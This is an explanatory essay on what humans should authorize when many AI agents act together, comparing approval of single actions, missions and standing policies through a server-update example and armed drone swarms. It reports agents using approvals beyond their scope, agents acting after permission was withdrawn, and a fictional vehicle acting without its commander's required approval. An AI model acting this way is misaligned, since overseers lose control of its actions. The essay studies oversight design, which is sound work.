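# Actions, missions or policies: what humans should authorize when many AI agents act together

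## What a person can authorize: an action, a mission or a policy

Authorizing AI agents means giving them permission before they act. The permission comes from a person entitled to give it, and it can go to one agent or a group. When a single agent does one thing at a time, the person only has to approve or reject each action. When twenty agents work on the same job, someone also has to decide how much each approval covers. It could cover one action, such as a command, a payment or a strike. It could also cover the whole mission, or a policy, which is a standing rule the agents follow in cases nobody has seen yet. Companies that run software agents and armed forces that field drones both face this choice.

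### Agents that direct other agents

Most of these agents are programs built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text and code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the loop that makes such a program an agent. The program plans how to advance its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. This definition also covers an armed drone that uses AI to find its targets.

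An agent can also act as an orchestrator, dividing a task among other agents, called its sub-agents. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents in this or any other way, except in programming, where commercial tools already start several agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Delegation between agents complicates permission because a sub-agent takes its instructions from a program, and perhaps no person has agreed to them. Reid and colleagues point out that language models tend to treat any such instruction as legitimate. They hold that a sub-agent should generally receive only some of its orchestrator's permissions.

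Suppose a company uses an orchestrator and 20 sub-agents to install a security update on its 400 servers. Each sub-agent takes 30 actions an hour, such as copying a file, stopping a service, restarting a machine or checking that the website still loads. Together the sub-agents take 600 actions an hour, or one every six seconds. One administrator is responsible for the job.

We will discuss a military example together with this one. An operator launches a group of armed drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. The drones share their sensor data and divide the targets among themselves. Military writers use "engagement" to mean one use of force by a weapon against one selected target, so a single flight of the group may include many engagements.

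The American defence company Anduril describes its Altius drones as working in teams under a single operator, according to a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An Altius can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each potential target. How much one approval covers therefore depends partly on choice, not just on what the machine can do alone. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision in software too, and that a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

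### Permission, monitoring and accountability

Authorization happens before the act, and monitoring happens during it, when a person watches the agents and can stop them. Accountability comes afterwards, when somebody has to answer for the result. The administrator in the server example might authorize the update at 10 p.m., watch a dashboard until midnight, and explain to the directors the next morning why the online shop was down.

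Reid and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Oversight means keeping the agents' activity visible enough for people to interpret it and intervene. They also describe attribution, which means tracing an outcome back to the agents and principals who caused it.

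A system can easily have one of these and lack another. The directors can use a perfect log to find out which sub-agent restarted which server, but the log does not show that anyone agreed to the restart. *PegasusAI Studio*, a working platform on which coding agents help scientists run large computing jobs, is designed to keep the two separate. Its identity mechanism links an agent's actions to a user, and a separate approval setting determines which of those actions the agent may take on its own (*PegasusAI Studio*, 2026).

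### What the approver knows

The three units of approval differ in what the approver knows at the moment of saying yes.

Action-level approval is permission for one particular act, such as running a specific command on a specific machine or striking a specific vehicle. The approver can examine the act itself. Programming tools usually show an approval prompt before the agent changes a file or runs a command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a person can approve, edit or reject each proposed use of a tool, known as a tool call.

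Mission-level approval is permission for one undertaking with a stated goal, a known setting and an end. In software, this usually means approving a plan. For example, an administrator might know which servers the agents will update, on which night and in what order, but not every command they will run.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, bears on how well an approver must know the setting. As of July 2026, a "semi-autonomous" weapon could engage only single targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator had selected. The directive's examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flight of aircraft. Just Security infers from the repeated "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, though the directive does not fully settle the matter. This is a sensible place to draw the line between a mission, which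 covers tanks that somebody has found and looked at, and a policy, which covers tanks as a class.

A mission can cross that border when circumstances change. In a hypothetical case from the same article, the tank formation breaks up and seeks cover before the drones arrive. The operator approved a strike on a group in one place, but now only single tanks remain, scattered about the area. According to the article, nobody can be sure that the approval still covers them, and hunting them down would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original group.

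Approving a policy means permitting a standing rule that will cover cases not yet known at the time of approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people wrote such rules for an agent, divides the writing into two tasks, expressing a preference and deciding how it should apply to future cases. The second is harder. An administrator who approves the restart of one server knows which server it is, but one who approves "restart any server that is not serving customers" has to foresee what will count as serving customers at any hour, including on machines the company has not bought yet.

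In the two running examples, the approver would be agreeing to something like this:

| Unit | Server update | Group of armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restart the payment service on server 112 now. | Drone 4 may strike this vehicle, at this position, now. |
| Mission | Install this update on these 400 servers tonight between 10 pm and 4 am, 20 servers at a time, and stop if two fail. | Strike the tank formation found in this valley, within the next hour, and then return. |
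| Policy | Until further notice, install any security update from the manufacturer on any server with a backup less than a day old. | Until the commander withdraws this rule, drones on patrol may strike any armoured vehicle inside this area. |

Real systems seldom rely on only one kind of authorization. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve individual operations at run time, sixteen let the user set a scope, such as the folders or networks an agent may reach, and fourteen accepted written rules. On average, a system offered about two of the three. Scope settings and written rules are mostly standing permissions, although a scope that expires at the end of one session is closer to a mission.

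The units can also nest inside one another. A policy can leave some cases for a person to decide. The rules in the permission study, for example, could allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask each time. *PegasusAI Studio* shows a similar mixture in daily use. Its agents read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unprompted write there might alter the agent's own permission settings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that several tool calls may carry out a single decision that the user has already approved, so a new call need not mean a new request.

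Approvals at different levels may also come from different people. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike. An armed drone detects enemy soldiers in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to attack. With one second left, and the operator still deliberating, the drone fires and six noncombatants die. Nobody had approved that strike, but a campaign planner had authorized the drone to strike in remote areas. The public in the story argues about the operator's control, which Trabucco considers the wrong question. The planner's decision covered every vehicle the drone might meet in such places, not just the one the operator had a few seconds to think about.

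### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons more often classify systems by the human's role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies the same terms to AI systems in general and adds "human-in-command", for people who determine how a system functions at a high level.

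This vocabulary describes when a person can intervene, which is independent of the unit of approval, or what the person decides about. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, which roughly matches "in the loop" according to Just Security, covers both an operator who selects one tank and one who selects a whole formation. The administrator who approves the night's plan at ten o'clock and goes to bed is in the loop when she approves it and out of the loop by midnight. If she stays at her dashboard with a stop button, she is on the loop, but the plan she approved is the same.

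*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance. The card concludes that labels like “in the loop” are deeply ambiguous until somebody specifies which loop they mean. The unit of authorization is easier to name, since the pilot approved one engagement against one aircraft.

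A person can be in the loop, with a clear unit to decide on, and still contribute very little. Meaningful human control is the demand that the person's part be informed and effective. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with harm from weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set three requirements: the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must start the attack by a positive act; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" means more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs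 them to. The group asked for such control over individual attacks, but the phrase soon circulated without those words, and by 2014 UNIDIR was asking whether the control should apply to the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack.

### Three tests for an approval

One test of any approval is whether the approver exercises real judgement. People can agree to a request without weighing it, which is known as rubber-stamping, and this does little more than add a name to the record. It can happen at every level, whether an administrator is approving a command, a forty-step plan or a policy drafted by a supplier.

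A person must also be able to handle the workload. If the administrator approves every action in the server example, she receives 600 requests an hour, or 3,600 by four in the morning, and has six seconds for each if she takes no breaks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that approval of each action is already showing strain in industry. Approving the mission means one request that night, though it takes longer to read. A standing policy may mean no requests, because the work of thinking about it was done months before, or possibly never done.

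The last test is control over the joint result. Agents can each stay within their permissions and together do something that nobody permitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who wants one item, but the system gives two agents separate allowances to buy it, and both do. In the server example, two machines might hold copies of the same customer database so that one can take over if the other stops. If one sub-agent restarts the first machine while another restarts the second, the shop goes offline. An administrator who received those two requests a few seconds apart, among 600 others, could reasonably have approved each one.

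## The case for approving each action

The administrator who restarted both copies of a database, one request after the other, had six seconds for each decision. Defenders of action-level approval would blame that pace rather than action-level approval itself. Also, nobody who approved a plan the evening before could have known which machines would be running when she made those decisions.

Supporters of approving each action argue that some relevant facts do not exist until the agent acts. An operator who launches drones against a tank formation knows where the tanks were 20 minutes ago, but she cannot know that a bus will stop beside them or that a crew will climb out and surrender. Similarly, a system administrator who gives approval at ten in the evening cannot know that a backup will fail at two.

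Emily Defina, a legal adviser with the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that the main safeguard for weapons has to be the user's control at the point of use. The law of war calls for judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack, so human input at earlier stages cannot replace that control. She also worries that the further a decision is from its effect in time and space, the harder it is for the person who made it to predict what will happen.

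### One attack at a time

The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reaches the same conclusion through a legal argument, which begins with the point that the law of war is addressed to human beings. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying a legal rule, so a commander has to anticipate the results and judge whether they would be lawful.

The argument also rests on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose the means, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if necessary. Whether an object is a lawful target depends partly on the advantage that striking it offers at the time. So a person must judge each attack afresh, and a machine may not move from one attack to the next, or choose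 its own military objective, without a human decision.

Article 36 rejects programming these tests into autonomous weapons, which a supporter of the weapons might propose. It considers this an abdication of human legal agency, however capable the machine is. Better sensors cannot settle the dispute because it is about who has to judge.

In the group's account, one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, as long as it has some boundary in space, time or concept, so the group does not ask for a decision about every shot. It fears that autonomy will broaden what counts as an attack. If a commander could approve a whole campaign as one attack, based on its broad expected outcome, the campaign might include many strikes that would be illegal on their own. A shorter period and a smaller area let the commander assess the danger to civilians more exactly. On this reading,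 one approval could cover a strike on all the tanks in a formation that somebody has just found, but not a patrol that strikes whatever armoured vehicles it meets. The demand is therefore slightly looser than approval of every engagement, and close to approval of a tightly defined mission.

Article 36 concedes that existing law does not clearly restrict autonomous weapons this much, which is one reason it wants new rules. The draft that states were discussing in early 2025 would have limited the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. In its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 welcomed those limits but said the draft lacked a clear requirement that users understand the weapon and its likely effects where they use it. No treaty has followed. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*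 (2026), the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for one at a United Nations conference that November. The claim that the law requires control over individual attacks is still campaigners' interpretation, though the legal text supports it well.

The group Article 36 thinks practice is moving away from human approval of each action. Its March 2026 statement, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, describes a pattern of more attacks "with scant human evaluation" where armies use software to recommend targets, but gives no figures.

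### What the person is there to do

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that one of the person's roles is to act as a fail-safe. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that machines without fear or anger might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini can accept that this may be true on average, because a machine that errs less often overall will still err in places where a person would not. But their argument depends on the person noticing the error in time, and experiments are needed to find out how often people do.

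Requiring a person to approve each strike is also meant to keep someone accountable. A war crime requires intent or knowledge. If the weapon chose the target, the commander can plausibly say that she did not foresee the choice, the programmers and manufacturers can point to their own small parts in it, and possibly nobody is guilty. If a person approved the strike on that particular vehicle, a court can examine that person's decision.

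In response to that worry, the philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander sends the weapon only into settings where it can recognise lawful targets, and that a commander who sends it elsewhere is responsible for the damage. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander would have to know how the weapon will behave in that setting. She often cannot know this on a crowded battlefield, where civilians are moving about and other machines are reacting. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Burri's answer seems to me sufficient for a ten-minute strike in an empty desert but weak for a nine-hour patrol.

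An operator would be blamed for a one-second approval just as readily as for a considered one. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require training, and displays that let the operator understand why the machine proposes a target.

Finally, they want a moral agent to make any decision that affects a person's life, body or property in war. They draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful to let a machine pick the target, because then nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. This argument doesn't apply to actions like restarting a server, but the arguments about fail-safes and accountability apply to software with little change.

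None of this leads them to one rule for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, had already criticised the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, and also proposals that would forbid all autonomy, even in defences against incoming missiles. They prefer a strict default, with exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally:

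| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. | Everywhere, by default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it first. | Targets that planners chose beforehand, or settings without civilians, such as the high seas |
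| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it. | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects, such as incoming shells |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals set at the start. | Nowhere, unless time and area are so narrow that the choice still traces back to a person |

The approval prompt in a programming tool corresponds to level 3, which is already an exception for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat swarming as a reason for more human control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

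Yet Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some group approvals. If an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one, they count this as level 1 because the operator has defined the job so precisely. They would not exempt the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside an area the operator has marked out. An early Brimstone had only that mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser. Like Article 36, Amoroso and Tamburrini care more about whether a person has identified the targets than about how many there are.

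### Binding the approval to an exact request

In software, "approving an action" can mean very little unless the system ties the approval to what the agent then does. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, sets out a procedure for this. Applied to one of the 400 servers, it would go as follows:

1. The agent prepares a request without carrying it out. The request names the operation (restart the payment service), the machine (server 112), the exact update, and the conditions that must hold: server 113 is running, and the backup is less than a day old.
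2. The system computes a digest of the request, which is a short string calculated from its full content. If anyone changes a single character of the request, the digest changes too.
3. The administrator reads the request and approves it. The system stores her identity, the digest, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. Just before the restart, the system computes the digest again, checks the clock and the one-time number, and looks at server 113 and the backup once more.
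5. If everything matches, the system restarts the service and records the result. If anything differs, it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new request.

The lecture's example is a make-up quiz for one student. The approval covers the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It applies only if the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it, and it expires after 15 minutes. UT Austin contrasts this with the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent has to find the recipients and values while it is acting.

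*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) builds the same final check into a web browser that an agent operates. Before the agent sends a payment, the browser compares the recipient and amount with those the user approved. If either differs, the browser stops the payment and prompts a new request.

The condition about server 113 would also have saved the online shop, but only if the system checked it and restarted the machine in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each see the other's machine running and both go ahead with their restarts. Somebody would also have to think of the condition beforehand.

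### What goes wrong without the binding

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) from three agent products, whose makers had fixed all the flaws. In twelve cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, an agent might use an approval for changing support ticket 42 to change ticket 99 instead. A system that checks only whether a valid approval exists would allow this, because the approval is genuine and neither ticket has changed since it was given.

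In the other five cases, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for instance because somebody had rewritten the approved script or tightened the policy. The owner may also withdraw an approval while the agent is still preparing to act. If the service checks only that the file version hasn't changed, it will accept the work anyway.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. In twelve runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only the state of the files, all twelve publications went through. When it checked the permission at the moment of writing, none went through, and in eleven of the twelve runs the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission. Agents did poorly at checking permission themselves in a related study, where all five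 models mostly completed their tasks without valid permission when nobody notified them of a change, even where they could have looked it up.

Binding has a limit too, because a digest protects only what it includes. An approved script may call other files, and those files can change while the script stays the same. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reports this pattern in 296 of 542 commits, or saved changes to a body of code. In the server example, the administrator could approve an installation script at midnight, and another agent could then edit a settings file that the script reads. At one o'clock, the system could still confirm that the script had not changed.

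### Six hundred requests an hour

The main objection to approving each action is the number of requests. Suppose the administrator spends 20 seconds on each one, enough to read it and glance at the state of the server. An hour's 600 requests then take about 3.3 hours to review, so the company needs 3.3 full-time reviewers for a job it gave to agents partly to save labour.

Even that assumes reviewers never pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the company needs five reviewers.

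If the system refers only 2% of actions to a person, the administrator gets 12 requests an hour and spends four minutes reviewing them. However, something other than the administrator then has to identify the actions that need review.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for this problem. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. Its neglect time is how long it works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time is how long the person needs to set it going again.

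One full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the robot occupies the person only during the interaction. The share of her time that it takes is therefore:

interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a seventh of her time, seven robots take all of it. The number she can handle, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out, is the inverse of that share:

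fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A sub-agent in the server example works for two minutes between requests, and each review takes 20 seconds, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or 7. The administrator reviews one agent's request, spends two minutes on the other six agents, and returns to the first as it makes its next request. Twenty agents therefore need 2.9 administrators. The earlier figure was 3.3, but each agent now pauses during its review and so makes about 26 requests an hour instead of 30.

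Real requests do not arrive in such good order. Two agents may ask at once, and then one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time, since the vehicle performs poorly throughout both:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each sub-agent waits 40 seconds before the administrator reaches its request, the fan-out drops from 7 to 3, and the 20 agents need seven people.

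Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including waiting time lowered the number of drones one person was predicted to control by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Most of the delay did not come from queues. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice that they needed help.

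With only three people on each version, the percentages are rough. They may also be too high for approval systems, where the agent stops and asks, so the person has less to notice. The harm from waiting also depends on the agent. A drone circling over a target burns fuel and may lose the target, and a sub-agent that has stopped the payment service prolongs the outage while it waits for permission to restart it. A sub-agent that has only copied a file can wait harmlessly.

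More recent work suggests that even the corrected formula is optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor believes it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models overestimated how many robots a person could handle. Its new model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between the actual and believed times grows.

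### How defenders answer the problem of volume

One reply is to require approval only for actions that affect the outside world. UT Austin would let an agent read files and edit its own working copy freely, but would keep exact approval for acts such as sending an email, publishing a grade or deploying software. In the server job, the restarts are the obvious actions to review. There are 400 in six hours, or about 67 an hour, and one administrator can review them in about 22 minutes of each hour.

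She would still face queues. If 20 sub-agents finish copying at the same moment and all ask to restart, the last one waits more than six minutes. A harder problem is that actions that need no approval can change what the approved ones do. For example, an agent that may edit a settings file without asking can change the effect of an approved restart, so this reply works only if the binding also covers the settings file.

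The agents could also work more slowly. In Grounded Curiosity, Defina suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. Olsen and Goodrich noted that slowing a robot raises its neglect time, which helps the supervisor but is a very poor solution if the robot needs to arrive quickly. For one administrator to handle all 20 sub-agents, each would have to work for 380 seconds between requests instead of 120.

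The company could also use fewer agents, perhaps seven, which would take just as long as slowing down all 20. The night's work contains 3,600 actions, and one person spending 20 seconds on each needs 20 hours to read them, so adding agents beyond what the reviewer can keep up with only leaves more actions waiting for approval.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the slower pace a benefit in war because it ties the speed of attacks to human reaction times and reduces the chance that opposing machines, reacting to each other, will start a conflict that nobody intended. They make an exception for defences against incoming fire, which cannot wait. The administrator has less reason to welcome the delay. An update that starts at ten in the evening would finish at six the next evening, with restarts throughout the working day and the last servers open to attack until the end. If she has to finish overnight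 and alone, her only workable reply is to approve just the restarts.

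## The case for approving the mission

The administrator could also finish by morning if, at ten in the evening, she reviewed the plan for all 400 servers for half an hour, changed what she disliked, approved it once and let the agents carry it out. Half an hour is far longer than the 20 seconds she could give to any single request. The plan also puts related facts together. For example, it lists servers 112 and 113 next to each other, so she has a fair chance of noticing that they hold copies of the same database and must not restart at the same time.

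Supporters of mission-level approval argue that people exercise most of their judgement while planning, and that whoever triggers the final action often has little left to judge. Much of their evidence comes from air forces, which have long separated planning a strike from releasing the weapon.

### How NATO chooses a target

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) describes how NATO decides what to strike. Because the published doctrine leaves a lot to professional judgement, she attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners.

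The process starts with politicians. The North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, sets the goals of a campaign and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. Six phases follow:

1. **Objectives.** The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the political goals into military objectives and then into specific tasks.
2. **Target development.** Staff work out which targets would serve those objectives. They check that the intelligence is correct and that an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The commander then approves, rejects or suspends each target at a board that includes legal and political advisers.
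3. **Capabilities.** Planners choose a suitable weapon or a non-lethal method for each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. **Assignment.** The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to particular forces, along with any restrictions.
5. **Mission planning and execution.** The assigned unit goes through similar steps in more detail. It then finds the target, fixes its position, tracks it, makes the last checks, attacks and looks at the result.
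6. **Assessment.** Staff judge whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the commander adjusts the objectives.

The phases of targeting overlap, and staff return to earlier ones as they learn more. Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work.

Her example of an oil refinery shows why so much of the work comes early. Striking the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. To find the right part, the planners need someone who knows refineries, and the analysis can take months. If nobody has done that work, an operator who first sees the refinery on a screen and has fifteen seconds to decide cannot make up for it.

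NATO distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting mainly by the time available. In deliberate targeting, staff have studied a target well enough to schedule an attack. In dynamic targeting, the target turns up unexpectedly, or staff knew it existed but had not found or studied it in time. People then work through much the same questions, but faster and with less information. The tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes before the drones took off is a dynamic target.

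### An F-16 over a military compound

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a blog post giving Ekelhof's own views, describes a routine deliberate strike. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, under heavy cloud and rain. The bombs are JDAMs, which use satellite navigation to steer to set coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast.

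The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. In this weather, the pilot will probably see neither the target nor its surroundings. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. By then, other people have settled nearly everything:

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Is the compound a lawful and useful target? | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander, before take-off |
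| How much harm to civilians is likely? | Planners, who judge the risk low if the pilot follows their precautions |
| Which bombs should the pilot use, and how many? | Planners, in the target package |
| Must the pilot ask again before attacking? | Commanders, who often waive this when the risk to civilians is low |
| When should the bombs fall? | The aircraft's computer suggests a moment and the pilot presses the switch |
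| Where do the bombs go? | Their guidance system, using the coordinates from the package |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law during the flight. The strike's lawfulness therefore depends on the planners, and the pilot has to trust them and the machines.

Ekelhof sees arguments on both sides about whether this is meaningful human control. The pilot responds to a computer's cue without seeing the target, which is close to the button-pressing that Article 36 rejects. But the pilot has read the package and knows what this weapon should do to this compound. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She calls this "distributed control", because many people decide different things at different times.

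This strike would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every weapon release, yet the pilot's approval would add almost nothing to the planners' judgement. That is a serious problem for the view that the last human act matters most. However, Ekelhof chose a fixed building with few civilians at risk, which is about the easiest kind of target to plan for. If a bus had stopped at the gate that night, the pilot would not have known. The case also describes what air forces do, and they could be wrong to do it.

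Planning done before a campaign may also cover only its first days or weeks. Ekelhof notes that analysing targets in a country NATO is not fighting is politically sensitive, so a campaign may begin with few prepared targets. Once the forces had used those up, they would mostly be reacting to events.

### The last moment when a person can change the outcome

Mark Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) uses the same doctrine to defend weapons that find and attack targets without further human input. He argues that the law of war governs the effects of an attack and does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A person can make the attack lawful by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon.

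Roorda thinks the decision made at the point of no return, after which nobody can directly influence the violence, deserves the closest scrutiny. A sniper reaches that point by pulling the trigger. A cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight reaches it after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. A machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires by itself reaches it at launch, although the first shot may come much later.

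The person who decides at that point should consider the present situation and how it might change before the weapon takes effect, the weapon's likely behaviour, the quality of the intelligence, and the relevant law and orders. If she isn't convinced that the result will be lawful, she should postpone the attack, cancel it or tighten the plan. Roorda's suggestions include a smaller area, a shorter operation, and targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby. He also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because she finds it harder to predict.

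Roorda explains well how a decision made at launch can involve real judgement. But his tank-hunting machine is allowed to attack any enemy tank it finds in the area. That permission is closer to a policy than to a mission, and Article 36 would not accept it. NATO's doctrine is more cautious when people search for targets. As Roorda describes it, a specific target ("enemy vehicle X at location Y") differs from a set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a unit meets a member of the set, staff must collect more data about it, and someone with the authority must approve the attack. A machine that fires by itself skips that approval. The doctrine therefore supports mission-level approval best when planners have already identified the targets.

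### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, also does not require a person to approve each strike. It says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The directive regulates such weapons but does not ban them.

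It does require limits on the mission. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained why it talks about judgement and not control. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement if she only presses a button reflexively to approve each strike the weapon recommends. On this view, a commander who thinks hard about where to send a weapon may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves all its shots. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a commander who signs a plan without reading it also exercises little or no judgement. The word "appropriate" also sets no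 minimum, so an official in a hurry could decide that a quick look at the plan is appropriate.

Directive 3000.09 was still in force in July 2026, when Just Security argued for updating its definitions. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a target of having the command partly working by October 2027. None of the deadlines Vincent lists is for revising the directive. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the Pentagon could rewrite the directive without Congress because it is only department policy.

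### From control to command

In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues argued for replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, a tradition with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

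In their fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and she picks the one that runs partly under trees. She tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed, to report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send her a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey.

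The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2% to 3%. It is allowed to do that without approval, and it tells the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through, when the message reaches her.

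Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative that a good human subordinate would show. It was probably the right choice, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But the commander had asked to hear about exactly this kind of change, and she replied too late to give permission, so the vehicle acted on its own interpretation of what she wanted. A weapon that did the same would be hard to reconcile with the American rule about ending the engagement or asking for input. The example is persuasive because the vehicle is trying to save someone and a mistake would only mean a longer drive.

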